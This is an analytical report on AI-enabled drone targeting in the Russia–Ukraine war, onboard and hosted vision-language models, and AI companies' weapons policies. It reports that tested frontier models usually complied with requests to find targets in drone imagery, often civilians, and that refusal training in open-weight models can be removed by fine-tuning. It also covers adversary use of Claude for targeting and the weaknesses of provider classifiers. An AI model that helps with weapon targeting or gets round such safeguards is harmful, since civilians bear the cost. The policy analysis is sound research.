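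Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from these tests had been reported by late August. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* describes Ukrainian drones that find, follow and destroy a target by themselves, while soldiers say that people still decide whether to attack. Both can be true if a person authorises the attack before launch and the drone then finds something to hit. But that gives the person much less control over the target than marking one vehicle on a screen, and the ministry doesn't distinguish between the two in its public statements.

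### Mass-produced homing on Russian drones

Russia uses terminal guidance on a large scale in the Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, reports that every mass-produced version has a basic homing system. The operator locks on to a target, and the software tracks it by contrast and movement and corrects the drone's course if the signal fails. The software does not classify the target as a tank, a car or anything else.

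According to the same report, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated attack drones. A Lancet costs around $50,000, while the first Molniya reportedly cost about $300 and versions with better cameras and a satellite link about $5,000. The most widely used Russian system in this comparison therefore works without the kind of object detector people usually associate with AI targeting.

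The Lancet's abilities are harder to establish. Its maker, ZALA Aero, says that improved neural networks help it recognise targets and strike their weak points. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that footage of one widely publicised strike on a fast naval drone looked more like manual piloting than automatic guidance. But a Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over on the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, ZALA Aero's civilian software for spotting wildfires, floods and faults in energy infrastructure, and infers that the military and civilian drones share it. The similar name is some evidence for this, but nobody has published an examination of the code.

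There is even less evidence for other Russian claims. The company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded them, and Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed had not confirmed seeing them.

CSIS also reports that Russian developers build government and military applications on open-weight language models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. In its four case studies of drone makers and drones, however, it does not identify any such model on board, and the free model it does name is a much smaller detector.

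### The V2U

The V2U is a small winged drone with attack and reconnaissance versions. CSIS concludes from recovered parts and the drones' behavior that the V2U is likely the first fully autonomous system Russia has used in combat.

The strongest physical evidence comes from drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in 2025. Those intercepted in June and July had mobile network modems, which could have kept them in contact with an operator. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, but they still carried a Jetson Orin computer and could navigate without satellite positioning. A person could load a mission onto these later drones before launch but could not approve or stop an attack afterwards.

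The V2U's onboard software reportedly included a trained version of YOLOv5, an object detector that Ultralytics released in 2020. If this is correct, the drone is the clearest public example of a free detector in a weapon that selects its own targets. The drone's developers would not have needed an account with an AI company, so no company would have had the chance to refuse their request.

CSIS cites Ukrainian technical examinations for the drone's components, but does not publish the model file or its list of classes, so its account of the software is hard to verify. It also says that the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is an odd description of a YOLO model, which gives every box a class label. The software may combine a detector with a simpler tracker, or one of the two descriptions may be inaccurate.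 CSIS also does not explain how the drone chooses which detected object to attack.

The main behavioural evidence is an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as both autonomous target selection and a group decision. But drones recovered in June and July still had modems, so their parts do not rule out an operator's involvement in the May attack. The case for full autonomy combines this attack, the better-described example of apparent target selection, with drones recovered later, which are better evidence that nobody was in control.

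The evidence for swarming is weaker. Observers have seen six or seven V2Us with distinctive wing markings flying in formation. CSIS suggests that the drones use their cameras to recognise one another, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this inference.

### Recovered chips and what they prove

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign electronics found in Russian weapons. In January 2026 it listed more than 5,350 components. From these, CSIS selected 705 drone components that could support onboard AI, including 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

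Companies headquartered in the United States made about 69% of the memory units, just under 57% of the processors and about 38% of the sensors, which together come to roughly 56% of the total. Chinese companies made less than 9%. The figures are based on where the manufacturers are headquartered, not on who sold the parts to Russia. CSIS identifies China as the main route by which Western electronics reach Russia.

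The figure of 705 includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, and the sensors CSIS counted include the accelerometers and gyroscopes that keep a drone level. Many of these parts would be in a drone with no learned model, so the figure doesn't measure how many Russian drones use AI. CSIS says that the presence of these parts doesn't confirm autonomous operation.

Nvidia's modules are more informative because Nvidia designed them for work such as computer vision. Investigators have found Jetson Orin kits in a V2U and in a Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone, and an older Jetson in a ZALA reconnaissance drone. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), markings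 on that module dated it to March 2025, long after Western countries imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia but acknowledges that resellers offer them widely and that it can't track each one. A Jetson Orin costs several hundred dollars and has many civilian uses in robotics, so a determined buyer is hard to stop even with hardware controls. Finding a module in a drone also doesn't show which software the drone used, because the same computer could run a YOLO detector, a program that matches the ground below to stored maps, or both.

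### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had selected its final target without an operator. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this drone and from other Molniya drones that struck the city.

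*NYT* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, summarises the findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so experts could see stored images of the terrain and read code indicating which kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack. The targets reportedly included propane tanks.

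The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering the drones at the end of their flights. They do not show that the drones chose their own targets, because a missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link. The terrain images explain only how a drone could stay on course. The main evidence that the drones selected targets is the recognition code. Investigators infer that an operator sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software then looked for a propane tank to hit.

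This is a reasonable inference, but outsiders can't check all of it. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that each contained a Jetson Orin module. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Meduza attributes the readable module to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, whereas The Insider describes the modules as coming from other Russian drones. The difference matters little if all the drones in the attack carried the same equipment, but the public accounts don't establish that they did.

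They also don't identify the model. It could be a YOLO detector like the one reported in the V2U, another free model, or one that Russian developers trained from scratch. A list of the objects it can recognise doesn't show which, because every object detector has one. People who have read the code may know which model it is, but they haven't published that, how often the software mistakes other objects for propane tanks, or whether it had detected a tank before the crash.

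Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition depends on what the operator selected. If the operator selected a general area and the software looked for any propane tank there, it was. But if the operator selected one petrol station and its tanks, a lawyer could argue that it wasn't, because these formed a specific target group and the software only chose among targets a person had already selected. The airframe doesn't settle the question, because ordinary Molniyas use the same one and only follow objects that an operator has marked.

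The drone did not get around a building near the petrol station it was targeting. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall, exploded before reaching its target and scattered fragments. The known failure was in flight rather than recognition, so better object detection might not have saved the three people who died. The petrol station was in a city, and a direct hit on a propane tank there could also have killed people.

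Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's 2025 paper on Ukraine, called these the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with an autonomous system. CSIS's report on Russia had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in April. Both statements can be true if those casualties were injuries, or if any deaths were not documented well enough to attribute them to the software.

### The sceptical assessment and what changed

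In early June 2025, a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. There was good evidence for this. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said that small drones had trouble following moving targets and that their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

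The last claim is hard to reconcile with a CSIS report from three months earlier that automatic recognition worked at an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. CSIS and the manufacturer may have been describing different drones and cameras, and the cheapest cameras produce very poor pictures. Still, the manufacturer has little reason to understate its own product's range, so its complaint deserves some weight.

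The Institute for the Study of War found that while machine vision matured, both armies had also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These are a simpler answer to jamming, because the cable connects the drone to its pilot without radio and the drone needs no AI.

The scepticism depends partly on definitions. The institute did not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if it could only follow a target that a person had chosen, and most of the guidance modules described above would not meet that standard. As an important exception, it reported that in May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist had observed Russian drones with coloured wings and Jetson computers that reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in test groups. The description closely matches the V2U.

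The assessment is now out of date on this point, because terminal guidance has since become common. The clearest evidence is Russia's thousands of Molniya launches. Ukraine's 2026 trial also suggests that several companies can now do what the manufacturer found difficult in 2025, including finding a moving target from more than 500 metres.

The V2U without a modem and the evidence from Zaporizhzhia strongly suggest that some drones do choose their own targets. But in August 2026 Meduza still described such drones as experimental, and said that machine vision was in use at scale only after an operator had chosen a target. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. No public source gives a reliable count of attacks by these drones or of how many hit what their makers intended.

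### Decoys, camouflage and missing error rates

Both armies use inflatable tanks, fake artillery and camouflage, and CSIS reports that these confuse recognition software as well as people. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make recognition even harder, for the reasons given in the previous section. Yet the same paper lists the ability to see through decoys and camouflage among the advantages of AI. Both can be true at different times, because a model retrained on pictures of the latest decoys can recognize them until the other side changes them. CSIS says developers therefore have to keep updating their models with new battlefield data.

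The Avengers team tests its models on a separate set of pictures that includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. CSIS does not report how the models scored on these pictures.

The most specific official figure is for Avengers, software that analyses video for human analysts on the ground and does not steer drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the software detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in its video streams and takes 2.2 seconds to find each item. The 70% is a recall figure. The ministry gives no precision figure, so outsiders can't tell how many of the detections are decoys, wrecks or civilian vehicles. An analyst watching the video can still reject those mistakes, but nobody can correct a drone that has no antenna to receive commands.

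## Vision-language models on the drone and over a radio link

The software that investigators have described in combat drones returns boxes around objects or follows a patch of the image. A vision-language model can also take an instruction in ordinary words and describe what a picture shows. But even a small one, with about 2 billion parameters, is more than 200 times the size of the small YOLO26 detector and takes seconds to run instead of milliseconds.

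### How a vision-language model turns an image into text

Suppose a power company photographs its lines from a drone and asks a vision-language model, "Is anything touching the cable?" An image encoder divides the picture into small squares and produces a list of numbers describing each square and what surrounds it. The language model can't use these lists directly, so a projection, usually a small network, converts them into the numerical format the model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then receives the converted lists, called visual tokens, and the tokens of the question as a single sequence.

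The model uses this sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, such as "A". The software adds that token to the sequence and runs the model again to get "branch", repeating this until the model produces an end marker. The chip can process the image and the question in parallel, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time.

*Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its image encoder has 675 million parameters and its language model 1.5 billion. The model used about one visual token for every square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture 224 pixels long became 48 tokens and one 1,120 pixels long became 1,200. The car in the earlier traffic example is 14 pixels long, half the length of one square, so small objects are also a problem for these models.

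An open-vocabulary detector finds objects named in a phrase, but doesn't write text. One part turns the phrase, such as "fallen branch", into a list of numbers. Another makes a list of the same length for each candidate box in the image. Training on pictures with captions makes the two lists similar when the phrase fits the picture and different when it doesn't. The detector scores each box by how closely its list matches the phrase's list, then returns the boxes and scores, as an ordinary detector does. It has to convert each phrase only once, so the extra computation per image can be small.

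*Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model similar to such a detector, built to keep drones away from pedestrians. The user types a word, and the model marks the matching pixels instead of drawing a box. It processed ten images a second on a Jetson Orin NX, an edge computer that weighs about 180 grams with its carrier board. To reach that speed, the software shrinks each image to 224 pixels, which would leave the 14-pixel car about 5 pixels long. The tests used only three words, "person", "car" and "truck", all of which a fixed-class detector already covers.

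### What words add to a detector

To make an ordinary detector find fallen trees, a forestry service has to collect pictures, label them and fine-tune the model. With an open-vocabulary detector, it can type "fallen tree" and see whether that works. The results depend on the training pictures, so fine-tuning may still be better for objects that rarely appear in captioned photographs or that look very different from above.

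A vision-language model can also handle descriptions that depend on several objects. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, had ten models pilot drones from written instructions, such as to fly to the bench beside a particular bin. In their hardest task, four drones had to read the numbers on three signs, add them up, and enter the corridor marked with the total. A detector could find the signs but couldn't work out which corridor to enter.

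Small vision-language models often get visual details wrong. Liao and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-2B 25 questions with definite answers, including counts, colours and the text on signs. It answered 60% to 64% of them correctly, depending on the computer. A closely related text-only model scored 76% to 80% when it received a written description of the scene instead of the picture. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from reading the image, although 25 questions are few and the two models are not identical. A written answer also normally comes without a confidence score, so the user cannot reduce false alarms by raising a threshold.

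Adding a language model can make a drone perform worse. In Cai and colleagues' simulated landings near a walking person, ordinary planning software succeeded 34% of the time. Using a language model with half a billion parameters to guide the planner lowered the success rate to 6%, because the model's answers were wrong or badly formatted. The success rate rose to 96% after the researchers gave the model a store of safety information and restricted its output to a fixed format.

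### Memory, speed and power on board

A model with four billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 2 GB and fits in the memory of a small edge computer with 8 or 16 GB. A trillion-parameter model stored the same way would take up 500 GB, about four times the 128 GB of memory in the Jetson AGX Thor, a much larger Nvidia edge computer.

A vision-language model needs memory for more than its weights. Park and colleagues needed 10.5 GiB to run a 2-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, although its weights take up only about 4 GB. Much of the rest is working space for the images and text the model is processing. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) excluded the 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano from its tests because the computer kept running out of memory. The failed tests compressed the weights on the device, which temporarily takes extra memory. Liao and colleagues did run Qwen2-VL-2B on an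 Orin Nano, using weights that had already been compressed. On a drone, the model also shares memory with the flight software, and Cai and colleagues could not fit their whole system into 8 GB.

A model's speed depends heavily on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory, because the chip has to read them again for each new token. According to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), the Thor reads 270 GB a second, against 8,000 GB for Nvidia's B100 data-centre chip. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 7 GB, so a Thor could produce at most about 39 tokens a second with it, and in practice fewer.

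Some large models reduce this work by using only some of their parameters for each token. *PhysAI-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for drones, lists DeepSeek V3.2 as having 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion per token. But the computer can't predict which parameters the next token will need, so it has to keep all of them available. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 336 GB.

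In *General-Purpose Aerial Intelligent Agents Empowered by Large Language Models*, Zhao and Lin (2025) ran the largest model in these onboard experiments, a 14-billion-parameter text model, on a six-rotor drone weighing 10 to 15 kg. The model produced 5 to 6 tokens a second, as did an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model. The computer drew up to 220 watts. The batteries held about 1,000 watt-hours for the computer and 700 for flying. Zhao and Lin used the drone for tasks including inspecting sugarcane and power lines, and describe their results as preliminary.

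At 5.5 tokens a second, a 20-token answer takes about 3.6 seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers about 55 metres. The table shows the same calculation for smaller models measured in 2026, including the time they take to read one image. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the measurements for the Thor.

| Model | Computer | Approximate power | Time for a 20-token answer | Distance at 15 m/s |
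|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, text only (Zhao and Lin) | Processor on a 10–15 kg drone | 220 W | 3.6 s | 55 m |
| 2 billion parameters (Liao and colleagues) | Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI accelerator | 7 W | 3.6 s | 53 m |
| 2 billion parameters (Liao and colleagues) | Jetson Orin Nano Super | 14 W | 1.5 s | 23 m |
| 3 billion parameters (Duan and colleagues) | Jetson AGX Thor | 60 W | 0.7 s | 11 m |

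Software and settings affect these times considerably. On the Orin NX, a more powerful computer than the Orin Nano, Cai and colleagues measured 2.8 seconds per answer for Qwen2-VL-2B and up to 7.6 seconds for other small vision-language models. By comparison, the nano YOLO26 needs 38.9 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor, and the same drone would fly about 60 centimetres in that time.

A model needs more power to watch continuously than to answer an occasional question. Duan and colleagues calculated that if a model reads ten images for every ten-token answer, reading the images takes 92% to 97% of the energy. Their 3-billion-parameter model used 25.5 joules per image with one common program and 8.1 with another. At 25.5 joules per image, reading ten images a second would take 255 watts, about four times what the computer drew in the tests, so the computer could read only about two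 images a second. Duan and colleagues suggest reusing results from earlier frames when little has changed, but they haven't tested this on a complete system.

A drone can avoid some of these delays by hovering while it waits, or by leaving the steering to faster software. Zhao and Lin's vision-language model describes the scene only once every few seconds to tens of seconds, while other programs avoid obstacles. Cai and colleagues' language model judges each type of object once, and the software stores the result. In 20 simulated flights through a town, the drone never needed the language model again after startup. This approach gives the drone some general knowledge about objects, but the language model can't help it respond to sudden events.

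### A large model over a radio link

A drone can instead send its pictures to a large model elsewhere. Weight and power then matter much less, but the radio link and the server delay each answer.

Cai and colleagues estimated this delay for a slow link of 100 kilobits a second. One picture of 384 by 384 pixels took about 8 seconds to send, and the hosted models they tested took another 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average to answer. In 10 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 150 metres. Sending could be much faster, however. Their picture used more than 5 bits per pixel, and stronger compression could make it several times smaller. Zhao and Lin's drone has a mobile connection of about 400 megabits a second, which could send the same picture in 2 milliseconds.

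With a fast link, most of the delay comes from the model and its server. *PhysAI-Bench* covers 30 language models, whose providers reported delays of 0.19 to 6.11 seconds and speeds of 4 to 246 tokens a second. These figures describe particular services at one point in time, and a busy server can be slower.

Park and colleagues show that a delay of a few seconds can greatly affect how well a model flies a drone. In their simulations, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash performed best at flying a single drone, completing 64% of its tasks with a typical delay of 3.5 seconds per step. They then tested each model in 20 flights with small real drones. Gemini succeeded in 9 of 10 flights to stationary objects and none of 10 to moving ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2 of 10 flights to moving objects. Even in the outdoor simulations, the moving targets travelled at only 0.3 metres a second, about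 a quarter of walking pace.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter open-weight model for flying. It took 0.6 seconds per step and succeeded in 5 of 10 flights to moving objects and 6 of 10 to still ones. Gemini did better on still objects. The difference between the model's overall score of 11 out of 20 and Gemini's 9 is too small to show that it flies better. The model ran on a data-centre graphics card rather than on the drone. It would fit in an Orin NX's memory but would probably run more slowly there.

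Jamming can cut the radio link, and transmitting can help an enemy find the drone or its operator. Engineers therefore look for ways to let the drone use a large model when the link works and still do some tasks without it.

*CoDrone* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three computers. A small network on the drone handles routine flying using black-and-white images. A nearby server estimates distances when the drone needs a better picture of its surroundings, and a vision-language model in a distant data centre can help with unfamiliar scenes. Another learned program decides when to ask for this help. The drone flew 40% further on average than it did with the comparison methods, and its navigation quality score was 5% higher. But the tests took place in a simulator, and varying the simulated network's speed doesn't show how the system would perform against an enemy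 trying to block the signal.

Park and colleagues found that dividing the work between models also helped. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 50% of the group tasks when it steered four drones itself, and 93% when it gave written orders to a separate model for each drone. The commanding model had to respond only every few steps, so its delay did less harm. The models steering the drones also ran on outside servers in these tests, so the whole group would still have depended on its links.

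### What GovAI expects, and when

GovAI concludes that general-purpose AI cannot yet match human drone operators. Small models respond quickly but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. Larger models can weigh context, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably in changing conditions, and they are too slow for many tasks. GovAI still expects armed forces to use less reliable systems where mistakes matter less, such as on unarmed missions or where no civilians or friendly troops are present.

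The drone experiments support the point about speed, and there is newer evidence on ability. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass a drone benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs. This suggests that ability is improving quickly and that the remaining obstacles are increasingly reliability, delay and size. However, one benchmark is weak evidence about performance in combat, where smoke, damage and deliberate deception are normal. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by TechSpot, supports military use of AI but warns that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

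GovAI forecasts that systems as capable as today's frontier models will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. The forecast assumes that drones' limits on weight, power and memory stay roughly the same, and that developers keep getting the same ability from smaller models at the recent rate. It covers only whether a model would fit, and one that fits could still be too slow or too unreliable to use.

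The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their frontier models, but suppose one has a trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 500 GB, so it would have to become 31 times smaller, or about five halvings, to fit in the 16 GB of an Orin NX, even with no room for anything else. To do this in three years, developers would need to halve the size every seven months, and to do it in one year, every two and a half months. Fitting the model on a larger drone with a 128 GB Thor would take only about two halvings. This helps explain why GovAI expects advanced autonomy to appear first on small numbers of large, expensive drones and on drones connected to computers elsewhere.

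How soon a drone can carry a model as capable as today's frontier models depends on how quickly chips improve and models shrink. By the time one can, the best hosted models will probably be more capable still.

The forecast is also less informative about single tasks. A drone that only has to follow one kind of object doesn't need a model that can also write software or discuss history. Park and colleagues' fine-tuning raised their small model's success at flying in simulation from 0% to 31%. The best hosted models did much better, but they are also far larger. The same fine-tuned model succeeded only 3% of the time at commanding other drones, which requires broader reasoning that the fine-tuning didn't improve.

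### Refusals in small open-weight models

Unlike a YOLO detector, a vision-language model can refuse a request in words. Developers commonly train general-purpose open-weight models on some examples of refusals, but there is little public evidence about how models small enough to run on a drone respond to military requests.

Evidence about larger models suggests that such refusals are unreliable. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports tests that asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied, and often targeted civilians. The models tested included the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are much larger than the 2- and 3-billion-parameter models in the onboard tests. Small models might behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to refuse more consistently.

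Many requests would give a model little reason to refuse, because a question such as "Where is the truck?" doesn't reveal why the user is asking. In a finished product, the model may also never receive a description of the mission. Cai and colleagues' safety software gives its language model the type of object the camera has found and allows the answer to include only whether the object can move and how much space to leave around it. This format leaves no room for a refusal, though its designers chose it to make the drone safer.

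Anyone who downloads the weights can write the model's system prompt and fine-tune the model to change its behaviour, including whether it refuses requests. A later version with stronger refusals doesn't change the copies people already have. Refusal training may still stop a casual user who doesn't modify the model.

### Large models at headquarters

Delay and weight matter much less in a headquarters, where an analyst choosing what to examine next can wait several seconds for an answer and the model can run in a data centre. The best-known case is the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the American company Palantir.

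*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a BBC report, says that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which also draws on the BBC, says that Claude sorted and analysed information. Sorting intelligence can influence which places officers consider attacking, even if people make every final decision. Neither description implies that Claude controlled a weapon or approved a strike.

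On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). The war with Iran began the next day. Claude was built into several Pentagon systems, and removing it took until October, about two months longer than planned.

Claude's role in particular attacks remains disputed. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, it had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). His statement suggests that a company can supply a model without knowing how a military customer uses it in a given operation. In November, Iran accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in its military operations (International Business Times, 2026,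 *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*). Iran is a party to the war, and its accusation doesn't establish what Claude did in any one strike.

Claude may not have been the only such model. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's claim that American forces also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in the attacks on Iran. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

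It is also hard to say how much difference AI made to the war. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* concludes that AI systems greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes but did not bring strategic success. That finding covers military AI as a whole, which is mostly narrow programs that help people process data, so the increase can't be credited to Claude or any other language model. Steckler also finds that drones still need considerable pilot involvement. He is a researcher at GovAI, so this is not independent support for GovAI's similar conclusion.

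The Pentagon has expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials were already introducing frontier models adapted for military use.

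## Refusals, usage policies and access limits on hosted models

Every request to a hosted model passes through its provider's servers, so the provider has several chances to block uses it objects to. This affects drone targeting only when someone uses the hosted model for planning, writing or analysis, because a detector already running offline sends no data to the provider.

### How providers restrict a hosted model

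Training a model on examples of declined requests makes it more likely to refuse similar requests. The examples also have to include requests that sound alarming but deserve an answer, such as a historian's question about missiles, so that the model doesn't refuse every request that mentions a missile. The trained model can still answer some harmful requests and refuse some legitimate ones.

A refusal applies to a single request, so it depends on what that request reveals. Someone who asks why a tracking program loses a moving object behind a tree could be filming cyclists or building a weapon.

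Providers can add classifiers, separate models that score requests or answers for signs of a banned subject, and block anything that scores above a threshold. When banned requests are rare, most flags can be wrong, as with an object detector looking for rare objects. If 100 of every 10 million requests concern weapon targeting, a classifier that catches 95 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes real-time safeguards in "select domains" and states that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

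Account monitoring can use more evidence than a check on a single request, because it covers many requests over time. A month of questions about cameras, radio jamming and armoured vehicles may reveal a project that one innocent question about camera angles would not. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit their access, or close the account. It also forbids banned customers from returning through another account. Google says in its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it looks for misuse with automated systems and human review. A ban stops further help, but the customer keeps any code the model has already written.

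Access limits apply earlier, when someone tries to open an account or use a particular ability. Anthropic restricts access by region, and people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programmes. Governments can also order a provider to suspend a model, though such an order could not withdraw a detector that someone had already downloaded. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that Indian developers lost access to them overnight.

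Access limits do not stop all misuse, as the Iran-linked use of Claude against American naval forces showed. But Anthropic could disclose that case because it had a record of the use, which the developer of a downloaded model would not have had.

Withholding a model's weights keeps drone makers from running a copy on the drone, but they can still send the hosted model pictures over a radio link or use it on the ground to write software. In both cases, the provider can examine their requests and close their account.

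### Weapons clauses at three companies

The rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish for their customers differ considerably on weapons. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons | Bans developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing them | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons" | No clause naming weapons, but bans facilitating violence, terrorism and illegal acts |
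| Drones and targeting | Names both | Names neither, though the general ban covers them | Names neither, but bans tracking people without their consent |
| Exceptions | Contracts with certain government customers | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Cases where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm |

Anthropic's clause is the most relevant to drone targeting. It bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and forbids customers to "weaponize or integrate weapons onto drones". In April 2026 the policy included a broader ban on developing "weaponization and delivery processes", according to a copy kept by the tracker ConductAtlas, *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). A separate section of the current policy bans tracking people without their consent, including for battlefield management. A request to follow a person in drone video could therefore break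 the rules even if the drone were unarmed.

The policy allows civilian drones. If Claude steers one without human approval where people may be present, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it at any time. The drone must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Military developers, by contrast, want a drone that continues its attack after the link fails.

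OpenAI's ban is short but broad, and its wording on weapons matches that of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). Google's policy leaves more room for argument, because a licensed arms manufacturer working for its own government could say that it was neither breaking the law nor promoting violence. An older copy of Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists "guides for building weapons" among the things the chatbot should not produce, but that is an aim for the chatbot's behaviour, not a rule for customers.

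All three companies allow for some exceptions to their usage policies. The published clauses therefore apply most directly to ordinary customers, while a defence ministry can try to negotiate its own terms.

### What the safety frameworks track

Frontier safety frameworks are separate documents in which companies list the dangerous abilities they test new models for and the protections they will add if a model has one. The 2025 versions of the three companies' frameworks had no category for conventional weapons or drones.

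Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that can do AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar list that also included harmful manipulation. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions could add conventional weapons.

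Some bans are backed by stronger safeguards than others. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added measures to make the model harder to manipulate and to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. A company can ban drone weapons in its usage policy without making a comparable commitment to test for them. This may help explain why the models Vals AI tested usually complied when asked to find targets in drone images, even though the companies' written rules forbid much of this.

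A reasonable argument for leaving drones out is that the frameworks concentrate on abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale, and detectors that recognise trucks are already available for free. That argument would be weaker for a model that could help coordinate thousands of armed drones.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

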